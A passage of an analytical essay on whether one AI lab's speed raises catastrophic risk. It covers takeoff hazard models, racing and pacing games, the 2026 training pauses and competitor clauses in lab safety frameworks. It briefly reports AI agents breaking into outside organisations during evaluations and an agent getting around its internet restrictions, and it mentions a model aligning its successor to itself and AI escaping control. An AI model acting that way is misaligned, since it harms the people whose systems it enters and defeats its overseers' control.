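Newer evidence is less reassuring. In November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic based on unusually deep access to the company. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. The public record can miss this because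 some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's unreleased models.

In the formula, a twofold increase implies a k of 0.5 if AI caused all of it and 0.25 if AI caused half, both well below 1. A self-sustaining loop would require AI to keep raising the speed, so a one-time increase is weaker evidence for such a loop than a continuing rise would be. Estimates of the increase rose from at least 1.5 times to about 1.9 times within about six weeks, but part of that rise came from adding newer internal models to the calculation.

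By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of task AI could complete 80 percent of the time in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier. His evidence and METR's may both be right, since they come from different companies and measure different things. An AI that can handle only short tasks may still speed up research if researchers give it thousands of them.

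Limited computing power could also keep k below 1. If the elasticity of substitution in the earlier formula for research effort and compute is 0.25, unlimited research effort on fixed compute would speed up progress by only 26 percent. If AI has already raised Anthropic's speed by 50 percent or more, either effort can replace compute more easily than the 0.25 figure implies, or growth in compute explains part of the speedup.

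Fermi's team, which built the first reactor in 1942, counted neutrons as it added layers of uranium and graphite, and used the counts to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. A rising speed-up in AI research could give a similar warning before k reaches 1. But the warning would help only if people could see it in time, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks from the published version.

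Even below the threshold, a feedback loop makes each contribution larger. A researcher whose work adds a week of progress also slightly improves the AI systems that help with research, so the total gain is a week divided by 1 − k. That is two weeks if k is 0.5 and ten if k is 0.9. Someone who works on automating AI research also raises k. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 makes progress 2 percent faster, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.91 makes progress 11 percent faster.

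## What reaching dangerous capabilities a month sooner does to the risk

If rivals are close behind, one lab's work may change only when someone builds a dangerous system, not whether anyone does. For example, labs might reach some dangerous capability in February 2029 with that lab's work and in March 2029 without it. If such a system is equally likely to cause a catastrophe in either month, the lab's work doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

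The date when dangerous capabilities arrive matters if protections improve in the meantime. With an extra month, researchers might learn to detect a fault in a dangerous system, or a government might finish a law. The earlier example of a contributor who kept the frontier one unit ahead for 20 months also relied on protections improving. It assumed that the danger would end at a fixed time, so something had to make the systems safe at that point.

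If a catastrophe that is certain to happen comes a month sooner, each victim also loses a month of life. If the victims would otherwise have lived another 40 years, this is about a five-hundredth of the loss from their deaths.

### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan's model of competing labs covers the takeoff, his name for the stretch from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts. It has four main parts:

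- **Compute** doubles every six months, whatever the labs do. At full speed, each lab spends 50 percent of it on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on customers.
- **Capability** rises faster when labs spend more compute on research and when their current models are better at helping. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. At full speed, labs take about 15 months to cover the first half of the range and 3 months to cover the second.
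- **Safety knowledge** builds up every month and makes all later systems less dangerous. A year of safety research at the usual share cuts every later hazard by 64 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute.
- **Hazard** depends on capability, pace and safety knowledge, written S:

**hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)**

Slower development gives S more time to grow before each level, but it also keeps each dangerous system in use for longer.

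Gan's main scenario assumes that three labs get through the takeoff in 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), where the AI Futures Project offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe.

The value of delay depends most on how productive safety research is, and Gan infers that productivity from the same example. The AI Futures Project guesses that a strict safety regime would cut the probability from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to explain the drop. He notes in his paper on risk ceilings that nobody has measured this productivity.

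### What one month is worth

The value of a month is the drop in cumulative hazard when dangerous capabilities arrive one month later. Gan finds that it is 0.083 at full speed. The extra safety knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108, and the longer exposure to dangerous systems raises it by about 0.026.

With a 25 percent chance of getting through the takeoff safely, one month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, which is the slope in the working formula.

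Many people would put the full-speed risk much lower than 75 percent. Gan also reports a 25 percent case and cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, though these don't assume a fast takeoff. The value of a month falls in proportion to the cumulative hazard:

| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Value of a month (cumulative hazard) | Change in probability (percentage points) |
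|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.083 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 0.017 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.0063 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.29 |

Even in the last row, a month of delay prevents almost 300,000 expected deaths if a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. This requires all three labs to reach dangerous capabilities a month later. If only one does, the hazard falls by a third as much.

A lab can also gain safety knowledge by taking compute from customers instead of from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), if customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent and no capability arrives later. That removes as much cumulative hazard as eight months of delay would at 0.083 per month.

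### When delay adds danger

If safety research teaches nobody anything, a month of delay has no safety benefit and only adds exposure. With a constant state hazard of 0.01 a month, each month of delay then adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. In Gan's scenario, the value of a month of delay is then negative at every speed, and even a common rule would not slow development.

So in this model it is hard to argue that timing doesn't matter. A lab that says its speed adds no risk because rivals would arrive anyway also has to believe that people get almost no better at handling AI over time, or that the improvement happens to equal the added risk from longer exposure. This is an awkward position for a lab that employs safety researchers to improve how AI is handled.

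The negative value also depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff, so that a delay postpones its end. He reasons that a system still under control by then could help make its successors safe. If the danger instead ended on a fixed date, a delay would shorten the time people spend with the most dangerous systems.

A faster takeoff also lowers the value of a month. If the same 75 percent risk is concentrated in 9 months, each month of waiting exposes people to more danger, and the value falls from 0.083 to about 0.046.

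For a short pause, Gan's paper on risk ceilings gives a simple approximation:

**value of a month's pause ≈ safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard while waiting**

At the start of the takeoff, a month adds 0.086 of safety knowledge, the hazard ahead is 1.386, and the system in use adds 0.002 of hazard a month, so a one-month pause reduces total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. Safety research would have to be about 50 times less productive before this pause stopped helping. But by month 15.9, the system in use is so dangerous, and so little hazard remains ahead, that a pause does more harm than good.

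### Which months matter most

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view and thinks slowing down matters most late in the takeoff. Moving too fast is riskier then, and more capable AI systems could help more with safety research, so each month of delay does more to reduce the risk.

Gan tested a version of this argument with a 12-month pause in which a lab moves its research compute to safety. He assumed that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and that half of what researchers learned at the start stops being useful. Under these assumptions, the best time to pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 points from pausing at the start.

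The rest of the disagreement may come from what labs do with their systems while they wait. Gan's pause leaves the current system in use, which is why late pauses are so harmful. The AI Futures Project says that if a lab caught its model trying to align the next one to itself, the lab should stop using the model and wait until it had good safeguards. That would remove most of the harm from a late pause.

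Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts what people alive today lose by waiting for the benefits of superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, his best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Because he weighs risks against benefits, his conclusion is compatible with a large increase in risk from reaching dangerous capabilities a month sooner. Someone could accept that going faster adds 2 percentage points of risk and still think the benefits justify it.

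### Compute that builds up during a delay

Labs can move faster after a delay because the supply of chips keeps growing while they wait. Suppose a takeoff would last 18 months with labs spending 50 percent of their compute on capability research, and they cut that share to 25 percent. Halving research compute cuts the pace by only 29 percent, so the takeoff would last about 25 months if the supply of chips stood still, rather than the 36 months it would last if progress were proportional to compute. With compute doubling every six months, Gan finds that it lasts 22.1 months.

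In his equations, if labs pause all capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff, they have four times as much compute when they resume. If they then spend half of it on research again, they finish the takeoff 11.2 months after resuming, only 5.2 months later than they would have without the pause.

A contributor's lead shrinks in the same way. Adding a month of progress at the start of the takeoff brings its end forward by only about a third of a month, because by then there is enough research compute to make up the difference quickly. A method that lets every later experiment use less compute is an exception, since it works like having extra compute every month.

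Labs can choose whether to use the extra chips to catch up. After waiting a year, a lab can follow its original path a year late with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. The 0.117 value of a pause at the start is calculated for a lab that repeats its original path, so the pause is worth less if the lab speeds up instead. In one of Gan's comparisons, the probability of catastrophe is 15 percent with a year-long pause followed by the original path, and 20 percent with a pause that starts six weeks later and ends with labs returning to their full research share.

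The AI Futures Project calls compute that an international agreement keeps out of capability research "dry tinder", because it could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. That risk is a good reason to plan how a pause ends, but it doesn't show that pausing is useless. In the 12-month example, the takeoff ends five months later than it would have without the pause, which gives researchers five more months to improve safety. The argument against pausing is also weaker if a pause makes investors buy fewer chips, which Gan's model rules out by assumption.

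### A safety threshold that moves

Gan's safety knowledge reduces the hazard in proportion, so it never reaches zero. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead let safety progress make a given level of capability completely safe. They model two firms whose capabilities grow at any speed from 0 to 1, and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed between those limits. The threshold stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparations. If D is the distance by which the frontier exceeds the threshold, then:

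**hazard = 0 if D is zero or less**
**hazard = λ₀ + φ(D) if D is above zero**

The constant λ₀ is the size of a possible jump at the threshold. The term φ(D) starts at zero and never falls as the frontier moves further ahead, though it may flatten out. A large λ₀ with φ kept at zero represents a sharp threshold, and a λ₀ of zero with a rising φ represents graded risk. The function can also combine the two, with no danger at first, then a jump, then a steady rise.

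Because the threshold moves, the total risk can change gradually even if the hazard jumps sharply at the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety progresses by half a unit a month, λ₀ is 0.01 a month, and each unit above the threshold adds another 0.002 to the monthly hazard. The firms advance to some level and then pause until safety catches up.

| Frontier when the firms pause | Months until safety catches up | Cumulative hazard | Hazard added by one more unit of capability |
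|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 1 unit above | 2 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| 4 units above | 8 | 0.112 | 0.038 |

A firm that goes a tenth of a unit past the threshold faces the full jump in hazard, but only for about six days, so adds about 0.002 to the cumulative hazard. How far labs overshoot therefore matters more than whether they cross. A contributor adds nothing if the frontier will stay at or below the threshold, and otherwise adds more the further ahead it already is.

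If the firms never pause, the gap keeps growing and a disaster is eventually certain, so an extra unit of progress makes it happen sooner but no more likely. Whether the firms would pause depends on how each expects the other to respond.

Delay can never add danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a lower frontier on a given date means the same or lower hazard on that date. Unlike in Gan's model, the danger has no end point that moving slowly could postpone. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety improves at the same speed whatever the labs do, which many people in the industry would dispute.

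### Whether safety needs time or better models

*Against racing to AGI* considers the view that safety research advances mostly when the frontier does. Researchers may need powerful systems to tell whether a safety method works on them, and those systems may also do much of the safety research themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the safety threshold would then stop moving whenever the frontier stopped. If the threshold depended only on the frontier's level, a month's delay would add no safety.

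The paper replies that speed still matters because researchers need time with each system. If labs advance twice as fast, each system can do only half as much safety work before its successor arrives, so safety research is further behind at every capability level. The paper accepts that researchers need powerful systems, and adds only that having them for longer helps.

The size of the loss depends on how quickly researchers run out of useful things to learn from one system. If safety progress at each capability level grows with the square root of the time spent there, doubling the speed of capabilities progress loses 29 percent of that safety progress, compared with half if it grew in proportion to time. If researchers learn nearly everything useful from a system in its first few weeks, the loss is close to zero. But labs tend to move people and compute away from safety research when they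 are racing, which would make the loss larger.

*Against racing to AGI* also points to protections that depend little on better models, such as laws, treaties and changes to institutions. AI might speed up some of this work, but legislators still have to deliberate, rivals have to reach an agreement, and institutions need time to adapt. Racing also makes labs more secretive, which leaves the public less able to decide what the rules should be.

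A single month can matter even when protections like these take years to arrive. Suppose a law would prevent a kind of catastrophe and is equally likely to take effect in any month of the next five years. A lab that develops the dangerous capability a month sooner within that period has a 1 in 60 chance of getting it before the law takes effect instead of after. If the capability has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe without the law, the lab adds about 0.8 percentage points of risk.

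## How rivals respond when one lab slows down or speeds up

Gan's value for a month's delay assumes that every lab reaches dangerous capabilities a month later. If only one lab slows down, the effect depends on its rivals. They might fill the gap by hiring the lab's researchers, winning its customers and speeding up. They might keep to their plans. Or they might slow down too, because they are less afraid of falling behind. If one lab speeds up, its rivals might similarly ease off, carry on or hurry to keep up.

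If one lab slows down and rivals fill the gap, its restraint barely reduces total risk. If rivals slow down too, total risk can fall by more than the lab's restraint alone would achieve. If they don't react, the effect depends on whether the danger comes only from the most capable system or from every lab's systems.

### Whose system creates the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard depends only on the capability frontier. If two firms are tied and one pauses while the other carries on, the frontier moves as before, so the pause removes no risk. A firm that is behind adds hazard only by changing what the leader does.

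A leading lab can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead. Suppose a lab is two months ahead of a rival that doesn't respond to what it does. If the lab pauses for one month, the frontier is delayed by one month, so the pass-through is one. If the lab pauses for a year, the rival passes it after two months and the frontier is delayed by only two months, so the pass-through is one-sixth.

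Gan instead assumes that each lab's own systems add to the danger, and that a catastrophe starting at any lab destroys the value of all of them:

**industry hazard = average of the labs' own cumulative hazards**

If three labs each control a third of the hazard, a lab that slows down removes part of its third even if the others don't react.

The two assumptions fit different dangers. If an AI system could escape its developers' control at any lab, each lab adds a separate chance of escape. A second system of equal strength may add much less risk if the danger is what the strongest available system lets an attacker do.

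### When one of three labs slows down

In Gan's main scenario, three labs race. If one rule held them all to the pace that was best for their combined profits, each lab would spend 0.06 percent of its compute on capability research instead of 50 percent, the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75.

He then holds one lab at a lower research share and calculates what the other two would choose.

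| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if a common rule sets that share for all | One lab's part of the common rule's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

An 18-point fall in the risk of catastrophe is large, but in the first row the lab has to give up almost all its capability research to achieve it.

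The 27 percent is close to the third of the hazard that the lab controls, but partly by coincidence. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the lab would have removed exactly a third of the cumulative hazard that a common rule removes, and the risk would have fallen from 75 percent to about 61 percent. That is only a fifth of the common rule's reduction, because when the hazard is high, the first cuts to it lower the probability only a little. The rivals' partial slowdown then lowers the risk by another 4 points. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent and the rivals didn't respond, the lab would cut it to about 18 percent, which is close to a third of the common rule's reduction.

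The table below shows the first row, where one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, under both assumptions about whose system matters. Rivals can raise theirs to at most 95 percent, because Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute.

| What the two rivals do | Risk if only the most capable system matters | Risk if every lab's systems add hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 95% | 81% | 68% |
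| Carry on at 50% | 75% | 61% |
| Slow down to 35% | 71% | 57% |
| Slow down to 0.06% | 6% | 6% |

If every lab's systems add to the risk, one lab slowing down lowers the risk in this scenario, even when the others speed up as much as they can. If the risk depends only on the most capable system, slowing down helps only when rivals slow down too, and it raises the risk if they speed up.

### What makes Gan's rivals slow down

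In Gan's model, labs compete for a prize, such as market leadership, and each also has some value that it keeps whoever wins. When one of three equal labs drops out, each remaining lab's chance of winning rises from a third to about a half. This has two opposite effects. Each lab's odds are closer to even, so a month's head start shifts them by more. But each lab also expects to be worth more, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, and a given gain in its odds is proportionally smaller.

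For a small cut in one lab's research, Gan finds that rivals slow down if:

**prize ÷ value each lab keeps anyway > N × (N − 2)**

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than a certain multiple of the value each lab keeps, and speed up if it is worth less. That multiple is 0 with two labs, 3 with three, 8 with four and 15 with five. A lone rival therefore slows down however small the prize is, but in a crowded field rivals slow down only if the prize is very large. The main scenario has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times the value each keeps, so rivals don't respond to a small cut by one lab. If one of the three drops out altogether, the same equations imply that the other two slow down as long as the prize is worth more than the value each keeps.

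The contest also explains why a voluntary pledge would not hold. Gan calls the fall in cumulative hazard that makes a lab accept one more month of delay its hurdle:

**hurdle for a racing lab = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), π is the prize's share of the industry's value (half), and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds (7.5 percent). With three labs, the hurdle is 8.3 percent, which equals the value of a month at full speed. Under a common rule the hurdle is r, because a delay for everyone leaves each lab's odds unchanged. At the coordinated pace, another month of delay removes 0.25 percent of hazard, so any lab that had promised to keep that pace would gain by breaking its promise.

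The contest between labs raises the hurdle, and so does each lab counting only its third of the hazard. When Gan removes only the contest, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent. When he keeps the contest but has each lab count all the hazard its research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent. He chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research, so the size of the contest effect is an assumption, not a finding about real labs. When he lowers the risk at full speed to below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces that share.

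Rivals can also respond to safety work by speeding up. In Gan's model of racing labs, if every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would still fall to 54 percent, but with the same safety effort under a common rule it would fall to 4 percent. A researcher who improves everyone's safety methods can therefore lose part of the benefit, because safer development makes it less dangerous to move fast.

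### Racing or pacing over time

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't react if a rival slows down. People often describe the choice between racing and restraint as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with two countries. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

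The paper rejects this as a guide to AI, partly because a country's choice can influence whether its opponent races. Suppose the opponent copies the country's choice with probability p and does the opposite otherwise. The expected payoff is then 2p + 4(1 − p) for racing and 3p for restraint, so restraint is better when p is above 80 percent. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so the 80 percent figure has no significance of its own. But a lab can't justify racing by pointing to its rivals unless it has a view on how they would react.

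Fudenberg and Koh let two firms react to each other at every moment. A firm's profit grows at rate α with each unit of its own capability and shrinks at rate β with each unit of its rival's. The safety threshold rises at speed g, where 1 is a firm's top speed. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant level of danger that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much to a firm as it really is. They find two cutoffs:

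**lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)**
**upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α**

A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that advances only as fast as safety. If both firms race, each unit of capability raises a firm's profit by only α − β, because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. When the hazard is below α − β, both firms prefer racing, and neither would keep to an agreement to go slower. If its rival never slows down, a firm loses the full α for each unit it holds back, so slowing down is worthwhile only when the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

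With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, as in one of their examples, the regions are:

| Effective hazard | What the two firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, one lab's slowdown can achieve almost nothing or make development permanently safe, depending on how its rival responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms are each worth 0.40 times current profit if both pace and 0.345 times if both race, so both prefer pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival that always races gets only 0.340, because it loses its lead and the race resumes. If the rival is instead ready to pace once it has caught up, the leader's slowdown leads to permanent pacing.

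A lab that speeds up also affects what its rivals do. Two firms can keep each other to a safe pace by threatening that both will race forever if either breaks away. A firm that breaks away then causes its rival to race too, so it adds far more to the danger than its own research does, not less, as the excuse that rivals would have done the work anyway implies.

Pacing also fails if the firms start when the frontier is already far above the safety threshold. The leader then prefers to race, even under the strategy that allows pacing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. The firms in the model know the hazard, so real labs that underestimated it might race when pacing would serve them better.

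Labs may also be able to hide their progress. Suppose safety advances at half a lab's top speed, and rivals see a new system four months after a lab builds it. A lab that secretly races while its rival paces gains two months of progress before the rival finds out. In the middle region, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the labs could shorten it.

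Both firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of disaster. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares moving first with waiting, so fear of being overtaken decides the outcome. This result excuses a lab for not slowing down only if restraint does not lower the chance of catastrophe. Restraint can lower it in Gan's model and, for a leader, in Fudenberg and Koh's.

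### How the number of rivals matters

A lab can add to the danger without building the most dangerous system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that differ in skill and choose a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and only the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster.

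Suppose the strongest team has a skill of 0.9, the second has 0.7 and takes no precautions, and a safety level of 1 would remove all risk. The leader can adopt a safety level just under 0.2 and still win, so the risk is about 80 percent. If the second team had a skill of only 0.4, the leader could adopt a safety level of almost 0.5, and the risk would be about 50 percent. The second team's higher skill therefore adds about 30 percentage points of risk, even though that team loses in both cases.

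*Racing to the precipice* reports that extra teams, and more enmity between them (how much each team minds a rival winning), can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that firms may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if being first is not a great advantage, or if the disaster would damage an economy they depend on.

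Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger rises as teams learn more about each other, while Fudenberg and Koh found that openness about internal systems helps firms pace themselves. The results may differ partly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once. They can use information to judge how much safety they can give up, but not to catch and respond to a rival that breaks away.

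Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises the chance that AGI ends in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

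This result weakens the argument that a lab's exit is pointless because its people and chips would move to its rivals. If they all moved, total resources would stay the same but fewer firms would compete for the lead, so in this model the remaining firms would shift some resources from speed to safety. The benefit would depend on how many firms remained and how the resources were divided among them.

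Gan finds a similar pattern when each lab keeps its own compute. When there are two labs, they devote 11 percent of their compute to capability research. With three labs the share rises to 50 percent, and with four it reaches the maximum of 95 percent. A new lab that enters as a safer alternative can therefore make the others race harder, and it should count that effect as part of its own contribution.

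### An experiment with two players

These models assume that each competitor works out its best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. They paired participants recruited online as rival companies developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds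 in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

They then explored the data for other patterns. The most robust was that players copied each other. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the effect was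 statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern seems to disappear or reverse.

Players' tendency to copy their opponents is the most relevant result for one lab's restraint. A player whose opponent chose Safe could have chosen Unsafe and pulled ahead, much as a rival lab might fill the gap when another slows down. Players were less likely to choose Unsafe after an opponent's Safe choice than after an Unsafe one. This is modest evidence that both restraint and speeding up encourage others to do the same.

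However, each player's risk of a setback fell only on that player, while an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The races were short, and each was between two members of the public, not lab executives. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating the copying as a measured causal effect, because earlier rounds shaped both players' choices.

### Short leads and the pauses of 2026

Epoch AI found that the leading AI lab changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. If only the most capable system matters and rivals don't react, a typical leader that stopped could delay the frontier by at most about seven weeks. The rankings cover only public models, so a lab's real lead may be longer or shorter.

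The pauses of August and September 2026 were the closest thing to a test of how rivals respond. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during its own evaluations, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

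After an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI went further and announced a pause in other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Rivals kept launching models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said earlier in September that his company had delayed a model over safety concerns, but he also implied that the industry did not need to slow down. OpenAI's progress did not stop for long, since AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year.

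These events can't show that rivals ignore a lab that pauses. Labs prepare a launch over months, so Anthropic and Google had almost certainly built their September models before OpenAI's second pause. The August pauses covered only part of each lab's training and were short compared with a seven-week lead. Both labs paused because they were dealing with break-ins by their own systems, so the pauses are not good evidence that one lab followed the other.

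The launches also fit both of Fudenberg and Koh's outcomes, because even when the firms in their model settle into pacing, the one that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits. A rival that speeds up after a pause may be filling the gap the pause left or may be about to slow down, and its behaviour after it catches up would distinguish the two. The share of compute that each lab spends on capability research before and after a rival's pause would be better evidence, but labs do not normally publish it.

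The evidence that labs follow each other is clearer for commitments that slow them down little. When Amodei called for pacing in September, he committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about hidden progress, such evaluators could make a later agreement on speed easier to keep. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, covers safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it doesn't limit how fast labs develop, so in his model each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before.

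Fear of antitrust action may also deter labs from slowing down together. Felstead (2025) raises this concern in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, while listing agreements to pause when models cross safety thresholds among the useful forms of cooperation. A lack of joint pauses is therefore weak evidence that no rival would be willing to follow.

Gan's analysis leaves out foreign labs, and a common rule for American labs would achieve less if labs elsewhere filled the gap. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, an American lab that speeds up to stay ahead of China may help start a race.

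## What one more dangerous model adds when others exist

Rivals affect how much danger a lab adds even if no lab speeds up or slows down. A model that could help terrorists may add little risk if an equally helpful one is already on the market. Several companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, the policies that set the capability levels at which they must add safeguards.

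### Competitor clauses

Companies call the risk that a model adds to a baseline its marginal risk. The baseline might be a world without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined competitor baselines in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. Of thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025, at least six explicitly or implicitly compared their models with competitors': Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

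Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation. In 2023, it had allowed this only in an extreme emergency.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company can lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also judge that total risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

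The other four companies were less explicit. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools already available. Google said some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, Meta's definition means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, because attackers could use the other one.

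### GovAI's assessment

Williams and colleagues think that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. Marginal risk shows how much a model changes the overall risk, and it is easier to estimate than the absolute chance of a rare catastrophe. They also understand why a company would not want to pay for safeguards that make nobody safer, especially if those safeguards put it at a competitive disadvantage.

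Before lowering its safeguards in response to a rival's model, a company would have to establish that the model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The main concern is whether it can, and none of the companies' safety frameworks explains how. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed a capability threshold, and it would know less about a competitor's. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential, so an outsider will tend to underestimate them.

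Williams and colleagues recommend that nobody accept the practice as standard without more analysis and public discussion. They leave specific remedies to later briefs.

### What the frameworks allow now

Anthropic has since removed its clause. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of those recommendations used to be promises that Anthropic made on its own, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world could become less safe. It says this has not yet happened.

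Anthropic can still cite the risk from other companies' models to justify going ahead, but under stricter procedures. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to seek regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

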